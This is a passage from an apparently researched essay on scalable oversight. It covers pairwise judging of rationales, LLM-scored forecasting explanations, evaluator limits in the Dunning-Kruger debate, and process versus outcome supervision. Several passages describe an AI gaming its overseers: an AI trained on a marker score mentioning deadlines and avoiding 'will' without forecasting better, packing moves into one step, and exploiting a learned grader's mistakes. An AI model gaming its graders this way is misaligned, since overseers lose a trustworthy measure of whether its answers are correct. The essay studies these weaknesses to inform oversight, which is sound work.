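
| Problem | Average share of answers correct | Novices chose the more accurate | Experts chose the more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a visual pattern | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Critiquing an argument | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Identifying an object | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Understanding a text | 75% | 69% | 87% |
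| Drawing conclusions from data | 74% | 74% | 86% |
| Locating a photograph | 62% | 60% | 65% |
| Applying logical principles | 61% | 60% | 72% |
| Updating a probability | 7% | 52% | 44% |

The last problem shows how a wrong rationale can look better than a correct one. A person without a flying licence comes from either group A or group B, each with 100 members. In group A 20% have a licence, and in group B 60% do. That leaves 80 people without a licence in group A and 40 in group B, so the chance that the person comes from A is 80/120, or 67%. One team gave this argument in a few lines. Another defined its symbols and wrote out Bayes' theorem, but calculated the probability for someone who *does* have a licence and answered 25%.

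Experts did best on problems that most teams had solved, and no better than chance on the problem that almost every team got wrong. That is discouraging for scalable oversight, which matters most on hard questions. But novices chose correctly 74% of the time on another hard problem, identifying the source of a document, which only 17% of teams had solved. This may be because a correct source is easy to recognise once somebody has found it.

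Novices did worst on a second argument-critiquing problem, where they preferred the more accurate rationale only 36% of the time. The problem had 13 rationales and 86% of its answers were correct, so only about two rationales can have been wrong. One or two persuasive wrong arguments, each appearing in many pairs, would be enough to produce that result.

Both groups also preferred the work of larger teams. The researchers estimated that novices would choose a 21-person team's work over a five-person team's 82% of the time, and experts 85%. Larger teams tended to be more accurate, so this preference counts in favour of the method.

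Raters made these choices quickly, with a median of 9 seconds for novices and 14 for experts, mostly because they had already read at least some of the texts in earlier pairs. The speed still suggests that they often relied on an overall impression. Across the nine shared problems, a rationale's accuracy correlated at 0.41 with how often experts chose it, 0.34 with how often novices did, and 0.27 with its word count. Word count may have predicted accuracy because people who put more effort into a problem also wrote more about it. An AI can easily produce another page, so length would probably be a much weaker sign of accuracy in its rationales.

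Marcoci and colleagues also trained a statistical model on features of the text, such as words that compare a case with past ones. The model predicted accuracy better than word count did for new rationales on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar problems it at best roughly matched word count.

### Fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair soon requires a lot of work, because n rationales form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. But if raters prefer A to B and B to C, it may be safe to infer that they would prefer A to C. A sorting method called an AVL tree uses this property, known as transitivity. Raters compare each new rationale with one near the middle of the existing ranking, then with one near the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on until they find its place.

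Ranking 100 rationales this way takes about 1,993 judgments with three raters per comparison, while having one rater judge every pair takes 4,950. For 1,000 rationales, the figures are 29,897 and 499,500. The method needs several raters per comparison because one early mistake can put a rationale in the wrong half of the ranking. With three novices per comparison, the ranking correlated at 0.91 with the full set of novice judgments, but at only 0.58 with one novice.

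Transitivity held in 90% of triplets for experts and 74% for novices. The novices' figure is about what random choices would produce if the researchers counted every triplet without a loop as transitive. Three pairwise choices among three rationales can come out in eight ways, and only two of those form a loop, so random choices would be transitive 75% of the time.

### How much a vote would help

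Someone guessing at random would pick the more accurate rationale in about 50 of 100 pairs. Novices picked it in 62, as we would expect if they knew the answer in 24 pairs and guessed in the other 76. Experts picked it in 74, which is equivalent to knowing the answer in about 49 pairs and guessing in the rest.

Suppose three novices vote and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

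0.622³ + 3 × 0.622² × 0.378 = 0.68

Seven novices with independent errors would together be right 75% of the time, slightly more often than one expert. But the agreement figures suggest that their errors were not independent. Two novices who are each right 62% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on only 53% of pairs. Allowing for easier and harder problems raises this to about 59%, but they actually agreed on 71%. Two experts with independent errors would agree on 62% of pairs, or 74% after the same allowance, but they actually agreed on 81%. The comparison is rough, because the observed agreement includes pairs with equally accurate answers, but it suggests that some rationales misled many raters.

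The table below shows estimates of how this affects a vote. The "shared errors" columns use a beta-binomial model fitted to the accuracy and agreement in the two studies. In this model, some pairs mislead nearly everybody and others nearly nobody.

| Raters voting | Novices, independent errors | Novices, shared errors | Experts, independent errors | Experts, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 74% | 74% |
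| 3 | 68% | 64% | 84% | 76% |
| 7 | 75% | 65% | 92% | 77% |

On these estimates, replacing one novice with one expert helps far more than adding six novices. Where most raters prefer the wrong answer, majority voting lowers accuracy. On the problem where novices were right 36% of the time, a majority of three independent novices would be right only 30% of the time. Copies of one language model judge could be an extreme case, since they are likely to share many biases.

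### Agreement and validity

Training, pooling and expertise all seem to make grades more consistent. The case for comparing arguments instead of scoring them is plausible but weaker, because these studies never tested both methods on the same material. Untrained novices reached a kappa of 0.41 by comparing short solutions to puzzles, and a single trained rater reached a reliability of 0.37 by scoring longer reports. Raters in forecasting tournaments have also agreed poorly. A comparison also shows only which rationale is better, so the ministry will still get a preferred forecast even if both of the AI's forecasts are bad.

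Making grades more consistent can even make them a worse measure of correctness. In *Better Together*, the criteria for the use of visuals and "makes accurate judgments" had little connection with the rest of the scale. Dropping both would make the scale more internally consistent, but it would also remove the only criterion with accuracy in its name. Even that criterion mostly measured clarity. Its three levels were "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", so a confident, precise but false judgment could receive the top mark.

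High marks for method have the same weakness. ICD 203 requires analysts to use techniques that reduce bias. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which the analyst checks each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Richards Heuer, who developed it, thought common sense justified it without an experiment. Mandel and Tetlock describe a test in which analysts who were trained in the technique and told to use it gave less coherent probabilities than untrained colleagues who reasoned in their own way. A grader who rewarded visible use of the technique would have favoured the analysts whose probabilities were less coherent.

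Immerman wrote in 2011 that a small set of studies had found a correlation between better tradecraft and more accurate intelligence forecasts, but Marcoci and colleagues could not get access to those studies. Most of the problems in their own studies came with the information needed to solve them, so a diligent rater could work out the answer and compare it with the one on the page. The official at the finance ministry can't do that with a default that may or may not happen within five years.

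## Scoring 55,000 forecasters' explanations against what happened

Readers in a forecasting tournament can't work out the right answer from an explanation either, but researchers can later score each forecast against what happened. One such tournament ran for four seasons from 2011 to 2015, and the accountability experiment took place in the last one. Over the four seasons, forecasters wrote 424,764 explanations on 498 questions that have since closed, so researchers can check whether better explanations came with better forecasts.

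### From counting words to marking patterns

Early attempts to judge forecasters by their explanations relied mostly on vocabulary. In a 2019 tournament, forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer. One wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, a first step toward a base rate. For *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program on 200 rationales to detect the second kind of argument from words such as "year", "average" and "highest". They used another program to measure how far a writer weighed conflicting considerations, using words like "however", instead of adding reasons on one side with words like "moreover".

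Among 485 people hired online for the 2019 tournament, accuracy correlated with using comparison classes at 0.18 and with weighing conflicting considerations at 0.20. In the 2011–2015 tournament, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. Forecasters in the final season could also tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Their ticks correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's detection of comparison classes in their text. Karvetski and colleagues also found that judging people on their reasoning lengthened each rationale by about 21 words, more than training did, but improved accuracy less than half as much as training.

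Four years later, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model read the explanations instead. They described sixty patterns of reasoning in ordinary English, called them Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted for nearly all of them whether the pattern would go with better or worse forecasts. Five of them show the range:

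| Pattern | What the model looks for | Predicted link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical Reasoning | Past cases, base rates or simple models behind the forecast | Positive |
| Timing | Use of how much time is left before the question closes | Positive |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | A probability that matches the direction and certainty of the text | Positive |
| Inside View | Attention only to the present case, with no precedents | Negative |
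| Extreme Confidence | Statements that something "will" or "will not" happen, or is nearly certain | Negative |

The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the question, the rules for resolving it, the date, the probability and the rationale. It scored each rationale for all sixty patterns at once, giving 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence and 2 for clear evidence. The researchers kept only each person's first rationale on a yes-or-no question. They dropped rationales under ten words because many were stock phrases from a menu, such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times. That left 55,463 rationales, which cost about $400 to score.

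The paper prints one of the explanations. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that the six-party talks over North Korea's nuclear programme would resume before 1 January. The forecaster wrote that time was running out, that the US kept insisting on discussing nuclear weapons, and that Kim "has not signaled willingness to do that yet". The explanation is 33 words long, close to the median of 35.

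The talks did not resume. Karvetski and colleagues don't publish the marks for this rationale, but the definitions suggest most of them. Timing should get a 2 because the approaching deadline is the main argument. Forecast and Rationale Align should also get a 2 because the text is pessimistic and the forecast is low. The rationale also looks like a clear case of Inside View because it doesn't mention that the talks had been stalled for years, which would have been the best evidence. Extreme Confidence is harder to mark because the writer never says that the talks will not happen, but a marker who has seen the 2% forecast might decide that the writer was nearly certain.

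To turn the marks into one number, the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that gives each pattern a weight and sets the weights of unhelpful patterns to zero:

marker score = constant + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₅₀m₅₀

Each m is a mark on a standardised scale, and there are fifty because ten of the patterns were too rare to use. For single forecasts, the researchers divided the questions into five groups, fitted the weights to past accuracy on four groups and used them to score the fifth, so a question's outcome never influenced the scores of its own rationales. Nineteen patterns kept a weight. Forecast and Rationale Align had the largest positive weight, and Extreme Confidence had the largest negative one. Inevitable or Impossible had the second-largest positive weight, even though it sounds much like Extreme Confidence. When patterns overlap this much, their weights partly offset each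 other, so individual weights aren't reliable advice on how to forecast.

### What the marker score predicted

The researchers measured the accuracy of a single forecast against a local crowd, the median of the eleven people who had forecast the question most recently:

advantage = (crowd's forecast − outcome)² − (own forecast − outcome)²

A positive number means the forecaster beat the crowd. The marker score correlated with this advantage at 0.19, compared with 0.06 for a score built the same way from the older word-based methods. For forecasters' average accuracy over a season, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39.

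Luck explains much of the difference between 0.19 and 0.51. Suppose the crowd put the chance that talks would resume at 5%, and a forecaster correctly put it at 2%. If the talks don't resume, the forecaster's advantage is 0.05² − 0.02² = 0.0021. If they do, which would happen one time in fifty, the advantage is 0.95² − 0.98² = −0.0579. The average advantage is only 0.0009, while luck typically moves the result by about 0.0084, nine times as much. Even a perfect judge of reasoning could predict very little about the result of this one forecast. When results are averaged over thirty similar questions, the effect of luck shrinks by a factor of about five and a half, to less than twice the average advantage. Averaging a person's rationales also removes some of the noise in the marking.

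Some of the 0.51 probably reflects who the forecasters were working with. One of the largest positive weights in the forecaster-level score went to agreeing with a teammate, which only people in teams could do, and teams were more accurate in this tournament. GPT-4o might also have memorized how questions from 2011 to 2015 turned out. A later dataset reduces both worries because people made its forecasts before any contact with a team, on questions that resolved in 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. With the weights from the old tournament unchanged, the correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters.

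These correlations are easier to interpret as choices between two candidates. If score and accuracy both followed bell curves, the candidate with the higher score would be the more accurate one with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π

That gives 56% for a correlation of 0.19 and 67% for 0.51. These figures are rough because Brier scores are far from normally distributed.

An overseer may know other things about a forecaster. The researchers compared several of them across pairs of consecutive seasons, fitting the marker score on the earlier season and testing it on the later one:

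| What the overseer knows | Correlation with accuracy, single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy, forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Marker score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| How small the person's updates are | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| How many forecasts the person makes per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text methods | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The best way to identify the better forecaster is to look up who was better last year. The gap between 0.70 and 0.55 may understate the advantage of using past accuracy, because the forecaster-level marker score in this test also used the number of questions each person had answered, which isn't a property of their reasoning. For a single forecast, though, the text was slightly more informative than the writer's record. When choosing which AI to rely on, the finance ministry should therefore prefer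 a long record of resolved forecasts from the same AI, but it may still learn something about the 15% from the two pages.

### What human raters rewarded

Karvetski and colleagues also used 58,104 peer ratings of 5,190 rationales from the last season. Forecasters had given these ratings without seeing the probabilities. A rationale's average rating correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast. For the same rationales, the marker score, fitted on the three earlier seasons, correlated at 0.23 with accuracy.

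Individual raters agreed poorly with each other. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.24 on the five-point scale, and the correlation between two raters averaged 0.33. But each rationale had about eleven ratings, and the formula for pooled raters implies that an average of eleven has a reliability of about 0.84. The remaining noise could only slightly weaken a correlation between the ratings and accuracy. The average ratings were therefore quite consistent, but they had little to do with how good the forecasts were.

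The ratings strongly reflected length. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating and at −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. Ratings were also higher for rationales made up mostly of verifiable facts (a correlation of 0.64). Those rationales did tend to come with better forecasts, but raters gave facts much more weight than they deserved. In a model that predicted ratings from length and all the patterns together, length had the largest weight. In the matching model for accuracy, the largest weight was a negative one on Extreme Confidence, which raters barely penalised.

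The raters tended to favour patterns of reasoning that went with accuracy, and they rightly marked down gut feeling and vague generalities. But they misjudged how much each feature should count. Across all the features, the weights that best predicted ratings and the weights that best predicted accuracy correlated at only 0.06.

It would be easy to blame length for the whole failure, but the published correlations don't support that. Removing the influence of length from the ratings, with the standard formula for a partial correlation, gives

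(0.07 + 0.62 × 0.03) / √[(1 − 0.62²)(1 − 0.03²)] ≈ 0.11

That is better, but still only about half of the marker score's 0.23. Even an overseer who ignored length completely would have been a weak judge of single forecasts.

Ratings did better at picking out good forecasters. Among 141 people with at least ten rated rationales, accuracy correlated at 0.40 with average rating and at 0.50 with the marker score, a difference that could be chance. Length does less harm here because it is somewhat informative about the forecaster. In the full dataset, length correlated at 0.24 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, perhaps because diligent people write more and forecast better.

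### Was it a fair contest?

The model had an advantage over the raters because it saw the probability forecasts and they did not. The pattern with the largest positive weight, "Forecast and Rationale Align", is impossible to judge without the probability, and "Extreme Confidence" is easier to judge with it. The researchers never tested the model with the probabilities hidden, so we don't know how much of its lead came from them rather than from the reasoning.

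The marker score was also fitted to outcomes, with a regression on tens of thousands of resolved forecasts finding the weights that best predicted accuracy. Nobody adjusted the human ratings in this way. The comparison therefore shows that text plus a large record of outcomes predicts accuracy better than unaided human impressions do, but not that a language model judges reasoning better than a person. The ministry has no resolved five-year default forecasts to fit the weights to.

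The later dataset came from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment in which people forecast quantities, such as a price, by giving a middle value and a range. Other participants rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Unlike in the earlier dataset, these ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the accuracy of single forecasts than the marker score did, at 0.19 against 0.16 across 42,809 rationales. For forecasters, the marker score still had the stronger correlation, at 0.46 against 0.33.

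Several things changed at once, so it is hard to say why people did so much better. The model used weights from another tournament, which reduced its second advantage. Whether a rationale helps with one's own forecast may also be a better question than how well it applies a set of guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues don't report whether these raters could see the forecasts. The raters still favoured long rationales, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and rating, so that preference doesn't always make ratings useless. The result weakens any general claim that people are bad at grading forecasts, and it suggests that the 0.07 depends a good deal on how the tournament collected its ratings.

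The models' consistency also depends on the set-up. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on the patterns with a kappa of 0.59, far above the human raters' 0.24, although the models were checking for described features while the people were giving an overall verdict. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time, only 60% of its marks matched the originals. When asked only whether the forecast and the rationale were misaligned, it gave 497 of 500 rationales the top mark for misalignment, which would have led an overseer to conclude that almost every forecaster was contradicting themselves.

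Perhaps the most important limit for AI oversight is that these forecasters wrote before the scorer existed, so none of them was trying to score well on it. An AI trained to earn a high marker score could learn to mention the deadline and avoid the word "will" without forecasting any better.

In one part of the study, training changed newcomers' reasoning with no measurable gain in accuracy. The tournament randomly assigned some newcomers to a course on probability, and their rationales then showed more statistical reasoning, more facts and more use of past data than those of untrained newcomers. The two groups' accuracy was practically the same (−0.12 against −0.13 standard deviations from the average forecaster). With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and earlier research on the tournament had found that training helped. The patterns that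 training improved had almost no weight in the marker score, so this isn't a case of anyone gaming the score. But an overseer who saw more base rates and facts in a rationale could have been seeing the effects of a course that didn't measurably improve accuracy.

### Most of the signal is at the bottom

To see where the scores were informative, Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts from lowest to highest score and divided them into nine equal groups. For each third of the list, the table shows how much average accuracy rose from the first of its three groups to the last. The rows use different units, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

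| Grade, and what it was grading | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker score, single forecasts | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Marker score, forecasters | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Human ratings, single forecasts | 0.05 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Later dataset: marker score, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Later dataset: human ratings, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
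| Later dataset: marker score, forecasters | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Forecasts in the lowest ninth by marker score were 0.13 worse than the crowd on the Brier score. If the crowd was right to say 10%, that is as bad as saying 46%. Two groups higher, the gap was 0.04, equivalent to saying 30%. Above that, a higher marker score meant very little for the accuracy of a single forecast. An overseer could use the marker score to spot a bad rationale, but could hardly use it to tell a competent one from an excellent one. For the same reason, keeping only the forecasts with the best-scored rationales did little to improve a crowd's median.

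What this means for overseeing a more capable AI depends on why it happens, and there are at least three plausible reasons.

One explanation is that a single serious flaw can ruin an argument, while the absence of visible flaws is only weak evidence that it is sound. A forecast about a debt default that misreads the repayment date is probably worthless, however good the rest of it is. A forecast with no such mistake can still be poor because the writer missed something the text doesn't mention. The weights fit this account quite well. The largest positive weight in the score is for alignment between forecast and text, but nearly every rationale showed some alignment, so the weight mainly penalises the few that didn't. The largest negative weights are for overconfidence and for citing only evidence that supports a favoured outcome.

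Flaws seem to matter more than virtues, but a single flaw doesn't seem to cancel everything else. If it did, adding up marks would be the wrong method. The researchers tried a more flexible model that could learn such a rule, but the correlation for single forecasts rose only from 0.19 to 0.22.

On this account, an overseer can keep rejecting bad answers from a more capable AI as long as the AI makes mistakes the overseer can see. As the AI improves, it will make fewer of these mistakes, and more of its answers will fall in the range where grades are a poor guide to correctness. Some of those answers will be wrong in ways too subtle for the overseer to notice. Low grades would still identify bad answers, but grading would lose most of its value because few answers would receive them.

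Another possibility is that good rationales simply differ less from one another, so that luck drowns out the differences. The Brier score makes this likely. If the true probability is p and someone forecasts q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is luck, which nobody can avoid. The second is a penalty that grows with the square of the forecaster's error. When the true chance is 10%, moving a forecast from 60% to 30% lowers the penalty by 0.21, while moving it from 30% to 10% lowers it by only 0.04. So a grade that tracked errors equally well at every level would still seem to work mainly among the lowest-graded explanations.

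The tournament's forecaster-level results support this, since accuracy kept rising through the middle and top thirds once averaging had removed much of the luck. The later dataset fits less well. Its researchers scored each forecast by its rank among all forecasts on the question, which removes the squared penalty, yet most of the marker score's gain was still in the bottom third, even for forecasters with at least ten rationales. Human ratings of single forecasts in the same dataset still separated better from worse in the top third, so readers could detect some differences among good rationales that the marker score mostly didn't capture.

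If luck were the full explanation, overseers would be in a fairly good position to judge an abler AI. They would lose little on average by failing to tell its best answers from its good ones, and with enough resolved forecasts they could eventually learn which AI was better. But the loss is small because of how forecasts are scored. When an AI proposes a treatment or a proof, the best answer may be much better than a good one.

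### Can evaluators recognise skill above their own?

The remaining explanation is that people can't recognise reasoning better than their own. The psychologist David Dunning has long argued something close to this. In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Dunning (2011) describes a double burden on people who lack a skill. They make mistakes, and the same gaps in knowledge stop them from noticing those mistakes or seeing when someone else has done better. For instance, judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical sentence.

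The best-known evidence concerns how people judge themselves. In one study, 141 students estimated how they had just done in an exam. Those in the bottom quarter thought they had beaten about 60% of the class, but on average they had beaten 12%. In an experiment closer to an overseer's job, Dunning and Justin Kruger asked the best and worst performers on a grammar test to grade other people's answers. The best performers graded much more accurately. After seeing those answers, they also raised their estimate of their own test performance from the 70th percentile to the 80th. The worst performers did not significantly change their estimates, even though they had seen better work than their own.

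Deanna Caputo and Dunning planted flaws in the methods of four studies and asked graduate students in psychology to critique them. The number of flaws varied, so some students missed more than others, but those who missed more didn't rate their own critiques any lower. An overseer searching an AI's argument for errors would have the same trouble, because finding few errors feels the same whether the argument contains few or many.

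*On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) extends this to the "flawed evaluator". Dunning concludes that because most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, they fail to recognise genius in others and miss superior ideas. He adds that pooling opinions can make matters worse when too few people can identify the best idea.

Critics think the self-assessment results are partly a statistical artefact. Suppose everybody, whatever their ability, guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. People in the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, will overestimate themselves by some 53 points, and people in the top quarter will underestimate themselves by about 23. This produces the famous chart even though the weak performers have no less insight than anyone else. A milder objection is that people have some idea of their ability but exams measure it with error, which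 also pulls the two ends of the chart towards the middle. Burson, Larrick and Klayman showed in 2006 that the pattern can reverse, with the best performers misjudging themselves most on tasks that felt hard.

Dunning replies that correcting for errors in the test hardly changes the result, and that weak performers also overestimate how many questions they got right, a judgment that requires no comparison with others. Offering $100 for an exactly correct estimate didn't improve their estimates, and nobody won the money. He also objects that Burson and colleagues relied mostly on trivia questions, where people often know that they don't know the answer. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, reproduced the pattern with its own data and then questioned whether such charts show what they seem to. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*,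 a newer study using preregistered methods found overconfidence among weaker chess players, even though chess players know their official ratings.

Most of this dispute matters little for oversight, because it concerns how people judge themselves. In the grammar experiment, the researchers could check the graders' verdicts on other people's answers directly, without relying on the graders' guesses about their own percentile. The experiment shows that unskilled graders make more mistakes, which is a weaker claim than the one about genius, that every grader's judgment fails at the level of their own ability. People can often recognise an answer they couldn't have found, as the crowd workers did when they picked out the correct source of a document.

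The forecasting data only partially support the strong claim. In the old tournament, human ratings stopped being informative above the bottom third, as Dunning would expect. In the later dataset, the raters came from the same pool as the writers, so many of them must have been rating better forecasters than themselves. Their ratings still separated good forecasters from very good ones. Replacing GPT-4o as the evaluator with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer and generally more capable model, lowered the correlation for single forecasts to 0.15 and raised it for forecasters to 0.54. If the evaluator's ability had been the main limit, the change would probably have produced a clearer improvement.

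The implications for AI are worst if Dunning is right. As an AI became more capable than its overseer, the AI's grades would stop rising, and they might fall where its best arguments looked strange to the overseer. Training on those grades would reward the AI for reasoning in ways the overseer already appreciates. Adding overseers of the same ability wouldn't help, though adding resolved forecasts would if the explanation were luck.

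Researchers could probably settle part of this with the tournament's records. The raters were forecasters who also had accuracy scores, so researchers could check whether the most accurate raters told good rationales from excellent ones when the others could not. Karvetski and colleagues don't report the ratings by the rater's skill.

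## Marking each step of a mathematical solution

A well-reasoned forecast can still turn out wrong, but a mathematical solution with no wrong step can't. Even in mathematics, though, a right answer may come from wrong steps. Suppose a problem asks how much simple interest a government owes after six months on a loan of $400 million at 5% a year, and an AI answers:

1. One year's interest is 5% of $400 million, which is $40 million.
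2. Six months is a quarter of a year.
3. A quarter of $40 million is $10 million, so the government owes $10 million.

The first two steps are both wrong, but the answer is right because the errors cancel. A year's interest is $20 million and six months is half a year, but the AI doubled the first figure and halved the second. This solution gets full reward under outcome supervision, which trains a model on final answers alone, but fails at step 1 under process supervision, which grades each step.

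### How a step-marking model ranks solutions

Paying people to mark every step is slow, so developers train a model to do it, known as a process reward model. People first mark the steps of many AI-written solutions, usually stopping at the first wrong one. The developers then train a language model to predict those marks. For each step of a new solution, the trained model gives a probability that the step is correct, and the usual score for the whole solution is the product:

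score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

With invented probabilities, the loan problem might look like this:

| Step | Flawed solution | Sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| A year's interest | $40 million (0.08) | $20 million (0.97) |
| Six months as a share of a year | A quarter (0.10) | A half (0.99) |
| Interest owed | $10 million (0.95) | $10 million (0.98) |
| Score | 0.008 | 0.94 |

To answer a question, the AI writes many solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so one bad step makes it low however good the other steps are. This avoids the problem van Gelder complained of in the intelligence rating scale, where high marks elsewhere could make up for terrible logic. It also reverses the usual bias towards length. Ten steps at 0.97 each score 0.74, while five score 0.86. Favouring shorter solutions is reasonable, since a longer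 one has more places to go wrong, but an AI in training might respond by packing several moves into one step.

### Two experiments with different conclusions

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. In the most process-based method, a model learned to imitate human-written worked solutions. In the most outcome-based method, a model was given five worked examples and then learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a trained grader picked the final one. Human annotators then looked for wrong steps in solutions with right answers.

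| How the model learned | What picked the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Grader trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Grader trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
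| Imitating people's solutions | Step-marking model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding final answers produced almost as many right answers, but far more of them rested on faulty reasoning. One model, asked how many face masks a man uses every two days, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer, 12. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, since each comes from 200 solutions and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% is midway between 7.9%, which counts only errors both annotators found, and 31.7%, which counts errors either found.

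Replacing the majority vote with a trained grader reduced both kinds of error, but how the grader had been trained made little difference. For the model that imitated people, a step-marking model picked only slightly better solutions than a grader trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that the answer-trained grader's predictions matched people's step marks 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time, which probably explains why the difference was so small. Spotting a bad step was probably easier for the grader than working out the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses this effect by training a verifier only on whether it predicts outcomes correctly, which also makes it better at checking steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may depend on mathematics, where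 wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

Their graders also helped decide when the system should not answer. When it declined the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, the error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. In forecasting, too, the lowest scores were the most informative.

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reached a stronger conclusion in favour of process supervision. The OpenAI team used MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, and models based on GPT-4. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current step-marking model rated highly even though the final answer was wrong, because each had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In smaller experiments, this selection made each mark about 2.6 times as useful.

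The finished step-marking model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time when it chose from up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. It beat both a majority vote and a grader trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent school examinations and competitions, with 100 solutions to each, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for the majority vote.

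The two graders had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used their large step-marking model in place of human labellers and trained small graders on the same solutions with different kinds of labels. Graders trained on step marks did best, followed by those trained on the large model's single verdict on each whole solution. Graders trained on a check of the final answer did worst, partly because that check passes solutions like the one to the loan problem.

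Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Uesato and colleagues' earlier study mainly to the amount of labelling. Uesato and colleagues trained their step-marking model on 1,560 marked solutions, about a forty-eighth as many as Lightman and colleagues used. Lightman and colleagues found that a little step marking does about as well as a lot of answer checking, and that step marking does better only with more marks. The studies also emphasised different measures. Uesato and colleagues saw the clearest benefit of step marking in the reasoning, whereas Lightman and colleagues counted only final answers, so some of the 78.2% of problems they counted as solved may have right answers but wrong steps. The two sets of results are compatible.

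Neither study tested what an overseer could do without the answer. Both teams used known answers to measure success. Uesato's annotators had a reference solution, and Lightman's labellers had the final answer. The method for finding convincing wrong solutions also depends on knowing which solutions are wrong.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Outside mathematics, faulty reasoning reaches the right answer much more often. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, had a small language model, Llama-2 7B, answer yes-or-no questions that require several facts. It was right 59% of the time, when coin-flipping would manage about half. GPT-4, with the relevant facts supplied, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of the solutions with right answers. So only about 11% of all the solutions were both right and well reasoned. (GPT-4's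 verdicts agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own, with a kappa of 0.62.)

Developers commonly train verifiers, models that choose among solutions, by labelling a solution good whenever its answer is right. Here, most of the "good" examples would contain bad reasoning. Kawabata and Sugawara tested such a verifier on sets of five solutions: one sound, two with the right answer but invalid reasoning, and two with the wrong answer. It chose the sound one 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. When they trained it on better rationales, which the language model had selected by comparing them in pairs, the rate rose to 39%.

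In a separate test, the better training raised the verifier's accuracy at finding right answers only from 67.1% to 67.25%. An overseer could therefore become a noticeably better judge of reasoning but hardly any better at finding correct answers, at least on questions where so many right answers come from guessing. More rounds of comparison made the selected rationales longer and the verifier worse at recognising sound ones. Kawabata and Sugawara think the problem is milder in tasks closer to arithmetic, where flawed reasoning rarely ends at the right answer. Consistent with this, better rationales helped least on a reading test that requires calculation.

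### Why developers went back to checking answers

In 2025, training for the leading reasoning models came to rely largely on checkable final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an especially simple version. For mathematics, the model put its answer in a box and a program compared it with the known answer. For code, a program ran tests. The only other reward in the initial experiment was for using the required format, and no one graded individual steps. The model's accuracy on a competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

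DeepSeek tried models that mark each step and gives three reasons for abandoning them. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult, since people can't mark enough steps and automatic marks may be poor. Third, a model trained against a learned grader ends up exploiting the grader's mistakes, so developers must keep retraining the grader. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns about this exploitation.

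One way to automate the marks is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step:

mark for a step = continuations that reach the known answer / all continuations

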